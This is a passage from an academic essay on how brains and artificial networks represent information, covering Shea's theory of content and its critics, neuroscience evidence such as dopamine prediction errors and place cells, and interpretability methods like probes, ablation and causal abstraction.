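Choosing between descriptions of the same cause is harder. The peanut rewarded the animal that reached for it, and we could explain the reward by its being a peanut, food or a source of fat. If we explain it by its being a peanut, we seem to need the further fact that peanuts are food. By the reasoning that excluded the retinal image, L should then represent food on the left. But food nourishes the animal because of what it contains, so perhaps L represents fat on the left instead. Shea's definition doesn't determine which description is right. Shea admits that the notion of a cause is somewhat indeterminate,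 and leaves open a similar choice in the case of the frog.

Egan's objection has force here. If a theorist chooses "peanut" because it is the natural word, that choice is a gloss. However, all the remaining candidates concern the thing on the animal's left, not its retina. Orlandi points out more generally that even if we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends entirely on our interests.

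Shea replies that if causation itself depends on our interests, content is no more pragmatic than the properties studied in other sciences, such as biology. Content would then not be a special case, but Shea would be conceding Egan's main point. If the causes of the rat's reward depended on what we wanted to know, then whether its place cell had made a mistake would depend on that too.

A milder dependence on interests is easier to accept. To adapt Shea's comparison, an editor may want to know how many words a text has and a printer how many pages, but each question has a definite answer. Likewise, once we ask what caused the rat's reward, the dot is not part of the answer. Egan can say that Shea still has to choose this question over Neander's, which is about what sets a signal off. Shea chooses it because stabilization, robust behaviour and internal computation tend to occur together in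 nature. That is a good reason to study content in Shea's sense, but it doesn't show that Neander's question is a bad one.

### Does calling it content add anything?

Shea answers the second objection by saying that we can't tell from correlations which outcomes are successes. The machines Catcher and Misser, for example, may rely on equally good correlations, and only a history of feedback could make catching or missing a success.

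This would be decisive if Egan relied on correlations alone, but Egan also says that all the facts in Shea's theory, including the history, together explain success without appeal to content. Shea anticipated this in his book. He wrote that anyone who accepts those facts has conceded everything he needs and is disputing only a label, but Egan denies that the dispute is verbal.

Physicists can explain why a kettle boils by describing the motion of the water molecules. Temperature still isn't a mere gloss, because that motion determines it. If Shea's facts determine content in the same way, an explanation that cites them is already an explanation in terms of content. If the facts are compatible with several contents and a theorist picks one for convenience, that choice is a gloss. So the second objection depends largely on the first. Egan herself finds Shea's theory acceptably scientific up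 to the selection of one description over the others.

Egan holds that content explains something only if scientists classify internal states partly by their content and a natural relation determines what that content is. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition meets both conditions, because what the brain can discriminate and decode limits which contents the researchers can assign, and changing a state's content would change either how well the system recognizes faces or how it does so. Even if this is right, it defends content only in some studies, and Heemskerk accepts that content may be a gloss in others.

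Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that Egan cannot treat vehicles as real and their contents as a gloss. To find a vehicle, neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something, such as the onset of a cue, which they provisionally take to be its content. They then revise both together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's firing rather than its rate, or that it is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies expect that Egan will have to be a realist about both vehicles and contents, or a pragmatist about both. Egan could reply that correlations guide this search, and that her theory already includes them. But Mace and Roskies are right that her division between theory and gloss is much neater than the research it is supposed to describe.

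### Is success the right thing to explain?

In *Content without Function* (2021), Rupert objects to Shea's emphasis on success. He argues that cognitive scientists mainly try to explain departures from a null hypothesis, which is what we would expect to observe if nothing interesting were going on. For example, under the null hypothesis, people's written answers to questions about a text would not correlate with the text. Among people who know the language, they do correlate, and scientists want to find the processes responsible. Scientists can do this without calling the answers successes or failures, as a parent might.

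Rupert adds cases in which success is hard to identify. People refuse to eat fudge in the shape of faeces although they know it is fudge. Someone throws a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. He proposes treating a signal's past relations to the world as variables in a statistical model and asking how much of a person's behaviour each variable accounts for. For example, one variable might be how strongly a unit has correlated with Pat's presence, and the outcome whether the person greets Pat.

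Shea replies that Rupert is describing everything cognitive science explains, while Shea is asking which outcomes count as successes. Success in his sense needn't be good, since an accurate representation can help someone catch a falling child or stab someone in the heart. He can also accept most of Rupert's examples. A delusion may lead to failure because it misrepresents the world, and the effect of "stamp" may depend on a resemblance between vehicles rather than on their contents. The statistical proposal doesn't tell us what is special about representation, because scientists in every field look for variables that account for others.

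The reply works if signals get their content from successful behaviour and keep it when they contribute to other behaviour. Rupert doubts that Shea can assume this, because on Shea's theory two signals count as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way. A brain may process a signal quite differently in a fit of frustration than in a successful search for food. Shea's published reply does not address this difficulty.

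### Do history and correlation each do some work?

In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez argues that in each of Shea's examples, only one of the two main parts of his theory, the correlations or the history, determines content. If it is the history, Shea's theory is ordinary teleosemantics. If it is the correlations, Shea has to rely on scientists' own descriptions to choose among them, and his theory is pragmatic after all.

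The place cell is a counterexample. The reward had two causes, the rat's location and the food's, so history alone doesn't determine which of them the cell represents. The cell correlates with the rat's location, but also with the dot and the visible features, so correlation alone isn't enough either. Only the rat's location both caused the reward and correlates with the cell.

Sánchez has a stronger case in Shea's discussion of how people estimate number. Suppose people learn to report how many objects they have seen by pressing a button, and how many tones they have heard by moving a slider. The same brain system is active in both cases. It could represent number in general, or the number of objects on some occasions and of tones on others. Sánchez argues that Shea can describe this as a single task of reporting number only if he has already decided that the system represents number in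 general. Shea does appeal to the specialization of the brain region, which he admits is not part of his framework. But researchers can establish whether one mechanism serves both tasks without assuming what it represents, because this is a fact about the brain. So the theory may be incomplete here without being pragmatic.

Sánchez also notes that Shea relies on experimenters' descriptions when he says that a monkey's reward depended on colour. The experimenters did choose colour, but their equipment then delivered the reward according to the display's colour, and would have done so whatever they had in mind. The parent's smile reinforced the child's clapping in the same way.

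The same criticism applies to robustness. Sánchez argues that if every evolved behaviour counts as robust, the requirement adds nothing to history. Shea avoids this by saying that a flower's closing at night is not robust if it depends on temperature alone, but is robust if the flower also responds to light. Sánchez says that we can then recognize robustness from the flower's present mechanism, so history adds nothing. That doesn't follow, because each requirement excludes a case that the other allows. The machine that reliably misses is robust but has no history, while the flower that responds only to temperature has a history but is not robust. Sánchez is right, however, that Shea gives no general rule for deciding when two inputs are different enough to count separately.

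### Cao's pragmatism

The philosopher Rosa Cao doesn't think one account of representation has to serve every purpose. In *What are representations for?* (2022), she distinguishes a person's conscious thoughts, patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest, signals that do a certain job, and schemes for mapping information onto physical states. Neuroscientists want to explain conscious thoughts, whereas a signal that does a certain job may help them connect the brain's wiring with behaviour. Cao suggests asking what we want the notion for in a given context.

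The explainer's choice is still constrained. Robins and De Brigard explain in *Introduction to the Topical Collection ‘Locating Representations in the Brain’* that Cao's account depends on probes, which are tools such as electrodes, brain scanners and decoders that researchers use to find structure in neural activity. A probe has to suit the kind of activity under study and be able to pick out the same structure again. Researchers also need evidence that the system uses that structure and that manipulating it changes what the system does as expected. A candidate structure can fail these tests however useful a theorist would find it. For this reason, *Contextual realism about neural representation* (2023) argues that Cao's pragmatism is compatible with a form of realism, and distinguishes it from Egan's view.

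On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Cao said that neuroscientists should be free to use "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representations. But she objected to switching between the two senses and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't".

Her conditions are more useful for finding representations than for deciding exactly what they represent. Suppose researchers can decode a rat's location from its place cells, and activating the cells for a different place sends the rat the wrong way. That would be good evidence that the rat uses the cells to navigate. But if each place has a different black dot, a decoder could identify the dot just as well, and activating the cells would have the same effect. To tell whether the cells represent the place or the dot, the researchers would have to move the dots.

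## How do researchers tell which signals a brain uses?

Neuroscientists often start by decoding. They record brain activity while an animal or a person encounters various things, and train a statistical model to infer from the activity which thing was present. If the model does better than chance on recordings it wasn't trained on, the activity carries information about those things. Researchers have used this method to decode people's locations from activity in the hippocampus, and the categories of objects from activity in visual areas.

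Successful decoding is limited evidence about what a brain area does. In a causal chain that runs from the eye through one brain area after another, no stage can carry more information about an object than the stage before it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) note in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that a sophisticated decoder can therefore recover an object's category from early visual areas, where the cells mostly respond to simple features. In such cases, the recognition may happen in the decoder rather than in the brain area.

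Many researchers use only decoders that take a weighted sum, since a single downstream cell could do the same. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, decoding information this way is evidence that it is usable, but not that the brain uses it. Pohl and colleagues also doubt that researchers should restrict decoders to weighted sums in advance. Single cells compute non-linear functions, and a brain has many layers of them, so it may well use information that a weighted sum misses.

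Shea cites a case in which a readable signal turned out not to matter. Neuroscientists had long assumed that activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) was important for certain decisions in monkeys. Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced the area with a drug, and the monkeys' behaviour did not change.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They were uncertain which brain activity involves representation, and preferred causal descriptions such as "responding". Pohl and colleagues sort the relevant evidence into four kinds, and think that neuroscientists implicitly agree on it despite this uncertainty. Let r be the neural response, s the feature it may represent and n some other feature. H is the uncertainty about a variable, I is mutual information,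 and a vertical bar means "given".

- **Sensitivity**, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- **Specificity**, I(s;r)/H(r), is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), is high if changing the other feature makes no difference to the response while s stays the same.
- **Functionality** means that later processes get their information about the feature from the response. It is a causal matter, so no measure of correlation can establish it.

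The first three run from 0 to 1. Pohl and colleagues illustrate them with a brain response to ripe apples, and some invented numbers show why a decoder's score is not enough. Suppose that 50 of 100 apples are ripe, and that 45 of the ripe apples and 5 of the unripe ones are red. A cell fires for every red apple and for nothing else. A decoder that reads this cell will be right about ripeness for 90 of the 100 apples, and the cell's sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53. But the cell fires for all the red apples, so it carries no information about which of them are ripe, and its invariance to colour is 0. The cell responds to colour, and the decoder did well because ripe apples are usually red.

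The researchers would discover this only if they thought to measure colour and had some ripe apples that were green. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) gives a less obvious example. People are less certain about the tilt of a faint pattern than of a bold one, so a neural response that varies with their uncertainty might merely reflect the pattern's contrast. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the response still varies with uncertainty when the contrast is fixed.

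### Starting from behaviour

Researchers using a decoder choose which feature to look for. In model-based brain imaging, they start with people's behavior and work out which quantities the brain would have to compute to produce it. In Shea's example, people repeatedly choose between pairs of abstract pictures, some of which are more likely to earn a reward. The chances of a reward change during the experiment, and people adjust their choices.

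The researchers first write down algorithms that could produce such choices. One algorithm keeps an estimate V of how rewarding each picture is. After an outcome R, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, it changes V by

α(R − V),

where α sets the speed of learning. A rival algorithm might simply repeat any choice that has just paid off. The researchers fit each algorithm to a person's choices, for example by finding the α that makes those choices most probable. They then run the fitted algorithm on the outcomes that the person received. If α is 0.2 and V starts at 0.5, three trials with one picture would go like this:

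| Trial | Outcome R | Expected reward V | Prediction error R − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Next they examine the scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They look for areas whose activity rises and falls from trial to trial with the numbers in one of the last two columns, and check that the areas are connected in a way that would let them compute these quantities in the right order. They repeat this for the rival algorithms to see which algorithm fits the brain data best.

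Shea was struck by how closely this method matches his theory. It looks for correlations inside the brain that explain, through an algorithm, how a person performs a task, and he thinks these properties constitute content. He adds that some of the method's assumptions still lack strong support.

In the table, the prediction error is positive whenever a reward arrives and negative whenever it doesn't, so an area that responded only to rewards would closely match the last column. To distinguish a response to prediction error from a response to reward, researchers have to check that activity after a reward is lower when the person expected the reward more. Even then, imaging provides no evidence of functionality, because nobody has changed the activity to see how that affects the person's choices.

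The match with Shea's theory is also only partial. The algorithm that best predicts people's choices has to predict their bad choices too, whereas Shea wants to know what explains their success. And the researchers have already decided that the quantity in the third column is expected reward rather than, say, the expected brightness of the screen that announces a win.

### A signal for surprise about rewards

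The best-known candidate for a prediction error in the brain comes from cells in the midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The hypothesis applies the same idea from moment to moment within a trial. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the usual formula:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V is the future reward the animal expects at each time, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1 unit, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on.

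| Event | Calculation | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Juice arrives, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| No juice arrives, after learning | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

*Addiction as a disorder of belief* summarizes recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues that fit this pattern. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, their dopamine cells responded to the cue and not to the juice, and if the juice didn't come, the cells fired below their usual rate. The same juice produced a burst of firing before learning and none afterwards, which would not happen if the cells signaled reward itself.

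On this reading, the signal's content is unusual because it concerns another of the animal's own representations. Shea accepts such contents. The algorithm compares the reward the animal expected with the reward it got, and uses the difference to correct the expectation. If the cells fired strongly when the juice was exactly as expected, the signal would be wrong, and the monkey would raise an expectation that was already correct.

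Later work has made this interpretation less certain. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, review evidence that the signal contributes to much more than attaching a value to a cue. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, researchers generally agree that prediction errors drive learning but disagree about how the brain computes them and what kinds of information they cover.

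*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* presents a more direct challenge, from experiments on mice. The mice learned more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards were further apart, in proportion to the interval. With a reward every ten minutes instead of every minute, a mouse would have 6 pairings in an hour instead of 60, but would learn ten times as much from each, and so learn the same amount in total. Standard models imply that it would learn more from the 60 pairings.

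The paper explains this with a model in which animals learn retrospectively, by working back from a reward to what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes one such model, ANCCR, in which dopamine conveys a causal association rather than a prediction error. The mouse experiments are strong evidence against the usual assumption about trials. They are less direct evidence against prediction errors, because the formula for δ doesn't specify how much an animal learns from a given error, and a defender could propose that this amount grows with the interval.

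Dopamine firing in Schultz's experiments would correlate with the difference between received and expected reward under either model. But on Shea's theory, the firing represents that difference only if the brain is running an algorithm that uses it, so the question of content depends heavily on which model is right.

### Colour or motion?

A brain can also carry information that it uses only some of the time. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to watch a patch of moving red and green dots and answer by looking at one of two targets. A cue on each trial showed whether to judge motion or colour. The monkey earned a reward for choosing the target that matched the dots' main direction of motion or their more common colour, depending on the cue. The strength of each feature varied at random,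 from about 5% to 50%. The monkeys completed 163,187 and 123,550 trials, and both largely ignored the feature that didn't count.

The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, in and around an area that helps to control eye movements. They analysed 388 recordings of single cells and 1,014 recordings that mixed the activity of several cells. Single cells were hard to interpret because most varied with the colour, the motion, the context and the coming choice at once. The researchers therefore treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a many-dimensional space, and used regression to find a separate direction in that space for each of these four variables.

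The activity still carried information about the irrelevant feature. Strong motion in the colour context shifted the activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion did in the motion context, yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the moderate motion had a large effect. A decoder for motion would therefore have worked well even on trials when the monkey was ignoring motion. The motion result held in both monkeys, but the colour result was clear only in monkey A. In monkey F, the activity for colour overlapped with the activity for the choice.

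To see how a brain might ignore a signal without blocking it, the researchers trained an artificial network on a similar task. In the trained network, a brief pulse of input pushes the activity away from a line of stable states that runs from one choice to the other. The activity then settles back onto the line, and the context determines where. Suppose that a motion pulse shifts activity by 0.4 along the choice direction and 1 along the motion direction, and that a colour pulse shifts it by 0.4 along the choice direction and 1 along the colour direction. In the motion context, the final shift towards a choice might be

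choice + 0.6 × motion − 0.4 × colour.

The motion pulse then produces a final shift of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the colour pulse produces a final shift of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. In the colour context, the two weights swap. These numbers are invented, but the network Mante and colleagues trained works on this principle.

Shea thinks the colour signal represents colour even on trials when only motion matters, because the same states guide the monkey's choice when colour matters, and a theory that gave them content only in that context would leave this out. That seems right, since a signal that an animal uses on half its trials is quite different from one it never uses, even if a decoder reads both equally well.

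Researchers still disagree about how the monkeys ignored the irrelevant feature. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex. But *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* reports that prefrontal activity changes as monkeys learn, towards a code that suppresses irrelevant stimuli. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, found that the context inhibited irrelevant responses in their trained networks, and confirmed this by altering the connections. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* lists studies for and against the idea that the brain blocks irrelevant evidence before it reaches the areas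 that make the decision.

More recordings of the same kind may not settle which algorithm the brain uses. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two models to the monkeys' prefrontal activity. Context changed the dynamics within the area in one model and slightly changed the inputs in the other, and both models fitted equally well. Both have separate inputs for colour and motion, so the contents that Shea assigns would probably apply under either model. In other cases the rival algorithms may require different contents, as they do for dopamine.

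### Changing the signal

Mante and colleagues had some indirect evidence that the brain uses these signals. When a monkey chose wrongly, the signal for the relevant feature pointed towards the target the monkey chose, though more weakly than on correct trials. But a signal can predict a choice without contributing to it, if both depend on something else. Stronger evidence comes from changing the signal while keeping the stimulus the same.

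Pohl and colleagues describe several such experiments. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion in particular directions. When Salzman and colleagues (1990) stimulated cells that respond most to one direction, monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. Other researchers found that damage to MT impairs the perception of motion. The stimulation result is more informative because the effect matches what the cells respond to.

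Stimulating LIP, the area that Katz and colleagues silenced without effect, changes how quickly a monkey reports a direction of motion. The two results are compatible, because the added activity may affect the monkey's eye movements even if the monkey can decide well without LIP, and another area may take over when LIP is silent. So stimulation shows that a signal can influence behaviour, but not that it normally does.

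Robinson and colleagues (2020) stimulated place cells for locations where mice had started a run or found a reward. The mice behaved as they would at those locations, although they were somewhere else. Whenever a certain place cell fired in a sleeping animal, De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres whose activation is rewarding. After waking, the animals headed for that cell's location, although they had received no reward there.

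| Signal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance | Functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and motion in prefrontal cortex | Yes | Low in single cells | Similar activity in both contexts (less clear for colour in monkey F) | Indirect, from errors |
| Dopamine and prediction error | Yes | In dispute | No burst for a fully expected reward | Not from recordings alone |
| Motion in MT | Yes | Not tested by stimulation | Not tested by stimulation | Yes |
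| Location in place cells | Yes | Yes | Yes, for particular sights, sounds and smells | Yes |

The evidence is most complete for place cells. They need some visual cues but do not depend on any particular one. This largely rules out the possibility that a place cell represents, say, a black dot on the floor, because the cell still fires in the same place after an experimenter removes the dot. However, when landmarks or the reward move, some place cells' firing locations move with them.

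### What the four kinds of evidence leave out

Researchers can show that a brain uses a signal without settling what the signal represents. For example, cells in the parietal cortex respond to the number of things an animal sees. When researchers inactivated such cells in monkeys, the monkeys stopped responding to number, so the brain clearly uses them. But in a human imaging study, each part of this region responded best to a particular number, and that number changed with the size of the items. Neuroscientists therefore still disagree about whether the region represents number or a mixture of number and size.

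Better measurements of sensitivity and specificity would not show what a signal represents either. The signal that fired for 45 dogs and 4 horses scores about 0.56 on both measures for "dog", and 1 on both for "nearby dog, or horse in poor light".

Invariance helps when a signal just happens to correlate with something, as with the dot, but it can mislead when an animal detects one thing through another. Suppose that the register r in Shea's robot responds to light, and that the light usually indicates where the robot is. Researchers who moved the lamp would find that r followed the light. If they held the light fixed, r would carry no information about position. All three measures would favour light. Changing r directly would make the robot stop somewhere else, but that would happen whether r represented light or position. On Shea's theory, r still represents position, because light contributes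 to the robot's success only by indicating position.

The frog presents the same problem. Its cells respond to a small dark moving thing whether or not it is food, so the first three kinds of evidence favour Neander's answer over Shea's. Pohl and colleagues do not claim otherwise, because they set out to organize how neuroscientists study representations, not to say what a representation is.

None of the four kinds of evidence directly tests whether a correlation explains success. Shea's test does, by strengthening or weakening one correlation at a time, but it is hard to carry out in a brain because researchers would need to control what a signal correlates with, not just how active it is. They would also need to know what earned the animal its rewards while it was learning. Mante and colleagues know this because they wrote the rule that connected the colour of the dots with the reward.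 The question is harder for dopamine. If a valve clicks just before every drop of juice, a signal that compares clicks with expected clicks will look the same as one that compares juice with expected juice. More precise recordings from the cells would not separate the two, but an experimenter could sometimes let the valve click without releasing juice and see which signal the monkey would have done better to learn from.

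## How can the conditions be tested inside an artificial network?

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this access to a brain. But the activation values alone don't show what they represent. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, many philosophers and psychologists have argued that even complete access to a brain would leave most of the work of explaining thought undone.

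### Three criteria

Harding divides a network at a chosen layer. The part before it turns an input into an activation, and the part after it turns the activation into an output. She then gives three criteria for when the activations represent a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural:

- **Information**: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
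- **Use**: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation**: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

The "pattern" is the full set of activations the network produces across the task's inputs. A single activation carries no information on its own, just as someone who doesn't know how a needle moves can't learn anything from one of its positions.

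Harding regards the criteria as building blocks that many philosophers accept, not as a complete theory. She also chooses the task herself instead of deriving it from the network's training, so her tests show what the activations represent relative to that task.

### What a probe's error proves

To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations and assigns a probability to each possible value of the property. They then test it on sentences outside its training data, so a probe does for activations what a decoder does for brain recordings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such work between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

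The usual measure of a probe's error is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the true value. Let Z be the property and h the activation. Even a perfect guesser who knew h would be left with some uncertainty about Z, written H(Z|h), and no probe's expected error can be lower than that. So

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

If half of the subjects are singular, whether a subject is singular or plural carries 1 bit of information. If a probe predicts this from the activations with a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it, provided the test set is large enough to estimate the cross-entropy well. A worse probe gives a smaller bound, but the bound still holds. A cross-entropy of 1 bit is inconclusive, because the information may be absent or the probe may have failed to extract it.

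Harding also thinks that success on new sentences shows that the information is exploitable in Shea's sense, which requires the correlation to hold for a single reason. That doesn't seem to follow, because training and test sentences from the same collection will contain the same mixture of coincidences. A probe trained on Shea's green meat and leaves, for example, would do equally well on new examples of both. Training the probe on one kind of sentence and testing it on another would be more convincing.

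### Probes that do the work themselves

Activations usually preserve nearly all the information in the input, so a powerful probe may itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sophisticated decoders in neuroscience can create the same problem.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed detecting such probes by giving them a second, meaningless task. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the label for each word.

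Hewitt and Liang tested probes on activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with nonsense labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They called the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

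Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may be due to its making it easier to tell which word is present.

The 0.8-bit bound in the example still holds however the probe reaches its answers, but the words on the page carry the same information. Control tasks are more informative about whether the information is in a readable format. Harding therefore uses them to decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for the rest of the network, assuming that the network doesn't get grammar from a memorized word list.

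Even that use needs care. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% at predicting randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, although another test had suggested that this probe was especially unlikely to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. A word's random label depends on which word it is, and the activations also carry that information.

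Researchers can also design a control for a specific confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so they were using information besides position.

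### Removing information

Suppose BERT reads "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the blank. A probe finds the subject's number in one of its layers. To learn whether BERT uses this information, Harding proposes an intervention that she calls "ablate". It has to meet two conditions:

- Every plausible probe for the subject's number becomes less certain.
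- Probes for all other properties give roughly the same answers as before.

If an intervention removes information from a network and the output gets worse in the way one would expect, the network was using that information. Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the intervention has removed only information about grammatical number, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may do worse at its task, but it still favours the singular verb, so the intervention must have disturbed something else.

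Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied a method of this kind to BERT. They wanted to distinguish a functional encoding, which the model relies on, from a spurious one, which a probe can read although the model does not. They trained a linear probe for number, whose weights θ pick out a direction among the activations, and removed the part of each activation that lay along it:

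h′ = h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ.

For example, if h is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1), then h′ is (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now 0, as it is for every activation treated this way, so the probe can't distinguish singular from plural. The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property.

The example also shows how this method can fall short of Harding's intervention. The method lowered the first entry in the list from 3 to 1, which disturbs any other property that depends on that entry. And a non-linear probe may still recover number from what remains.

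### Correcting a wrong signal

Now suppose that BERT wrongly prefers "wave", perhaps because its activation registers the subject as plural. Harding's "correct" intervention moves the activation until the probes for number are closer to the true answer, singular, again without changing other properties. If BERT now prefers "waves", the activation had misrepresented the subject's number. If it still prefers "wave", the mistake probably arose elsewhere.

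One way to intervene on an encoding is to apply gradient descent to the activation, instead of the weights, to reduce the probe's error. Harding suggests adding a penalty whenever the change alters the outputs of probes for other properties. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that intervening on a model's encoding of grammatical number improved its accuracy at agreement.

Taken literally, Harding's definition counts some correct signals as wrong. Suppose the probe already assigned a 70% probability to singular, but later layers put more weight on the nearby word "children". Raising the signal to 99% might correct the verb, even though the original signal was correct but weak. Researchers should therefore also check the probes' outputs before the intervention. This check fits Harding's informal account, in which a signal misrepresents when it leads the rest of the network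 to treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

A simpler method is to run the network on a second sentence that differs only in grammatical number and copy its activation into the first run. But this assumes the network represented the second sentence correctly, which is the kind of thing the test is meant to check.

### Disturbing other properties, or missing a copy

An intervention can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Suppose that removing grammatical number from BERT's activations also scrambles the information about which noun goes with which verb. BERT would then choose less reliably between "waves" and "wave", as the hypothesis about number predicted, even if number had played no part in the choice.

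Harding's second condition is meant to prevent this, but nobody can train a probe for every property. She suggests controlling for those that appear in any plausible explanation of the behaviour, and keeping the change to the activation as small as possible. Researchers can also compare that change with random changes of the same size. If a random change does as much damage, the damage is only weak evidence about number.

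The opposite mistake can occur because we don't know how later layers read an activation. If they read number in a way that the researchers' probes miss, an intervention could make all the probes fail without affecting the network's performance. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use number.

Harding provisionally suggests using only linear probes that are no larger than necessary, and training several to sample the ways the network might read the property. She notes that another group of researchers hides random parts of the activation while training a probe, so that the probe learns to find every copy of the information. The later layers may also have a backup that compensates for a change to the activation, or they may respond strangely if the changed activation is unlike any they normally receive. Harding therefore suggests looking at the effect on the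 next layer as well as on the final output.

A drop in performance is thus better evidence that a network uses a property than the absence of a drop is that it doesn't.

### Swapping values in a whole algorithm

Shea's theory requires the contents of a system's signals to fit together into an algorithm, which tests of one property at a time can't establish. Causal abstraction is a way of testing a whole algorithm at once. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

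1. Check whether the first pair matches.
2. Check whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer yes if the two results are the same.

Suppose one input is triangle, triangle, circle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. A second input is triangle, square, circle, circle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again no. If the algorithm runs on the first input but uses the second input's result for step 1, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes yes.

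If part of a network carries the result of step 1, copying that part's values from one run to the other should also change the network's answer from no to yes. The answer to both inputs is no, so the network can't produce the yes by repeating the answer to the other input. Researchers make many such swaps and measure the proportion in which the network and the algorithm agree, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

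The same units can carry both results. Suppose one unit's activity is a + b and another's is a − b, where a is the result for the first pair and b the result for the second. Copying either unit alone would transfer a mixture of both results, but the sum of the two units depends only on a. Researchers therefore look for a rotation of the activations that separates the algorithm's steps, then swap values in the rotated activations. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network matched the algorithm for this task only after such a rotation.

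They also connect the method to Harding's criteria. The result for the second pair carries information about whether that pair matches, the answer depends on it, and setting it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer. But suppose a network treats one odd pair of different shapes as matching. A longer algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the internal value means "a matching pair, or this odd pair", so the network has represented the pair correctly.

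The disjunction problem also arises for algorithms. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm might explain more, for instance if the wider system treats the odd response as an error to correct. Shea's theory gives another reason to prefer the simpler algorithm. If training rewarded correct answers, treating the odd pair as matching does not help explain the network's success.

### When any algorithm fits any network

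Researchers could use more complicated reversible mappings of activations than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has activations leading to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

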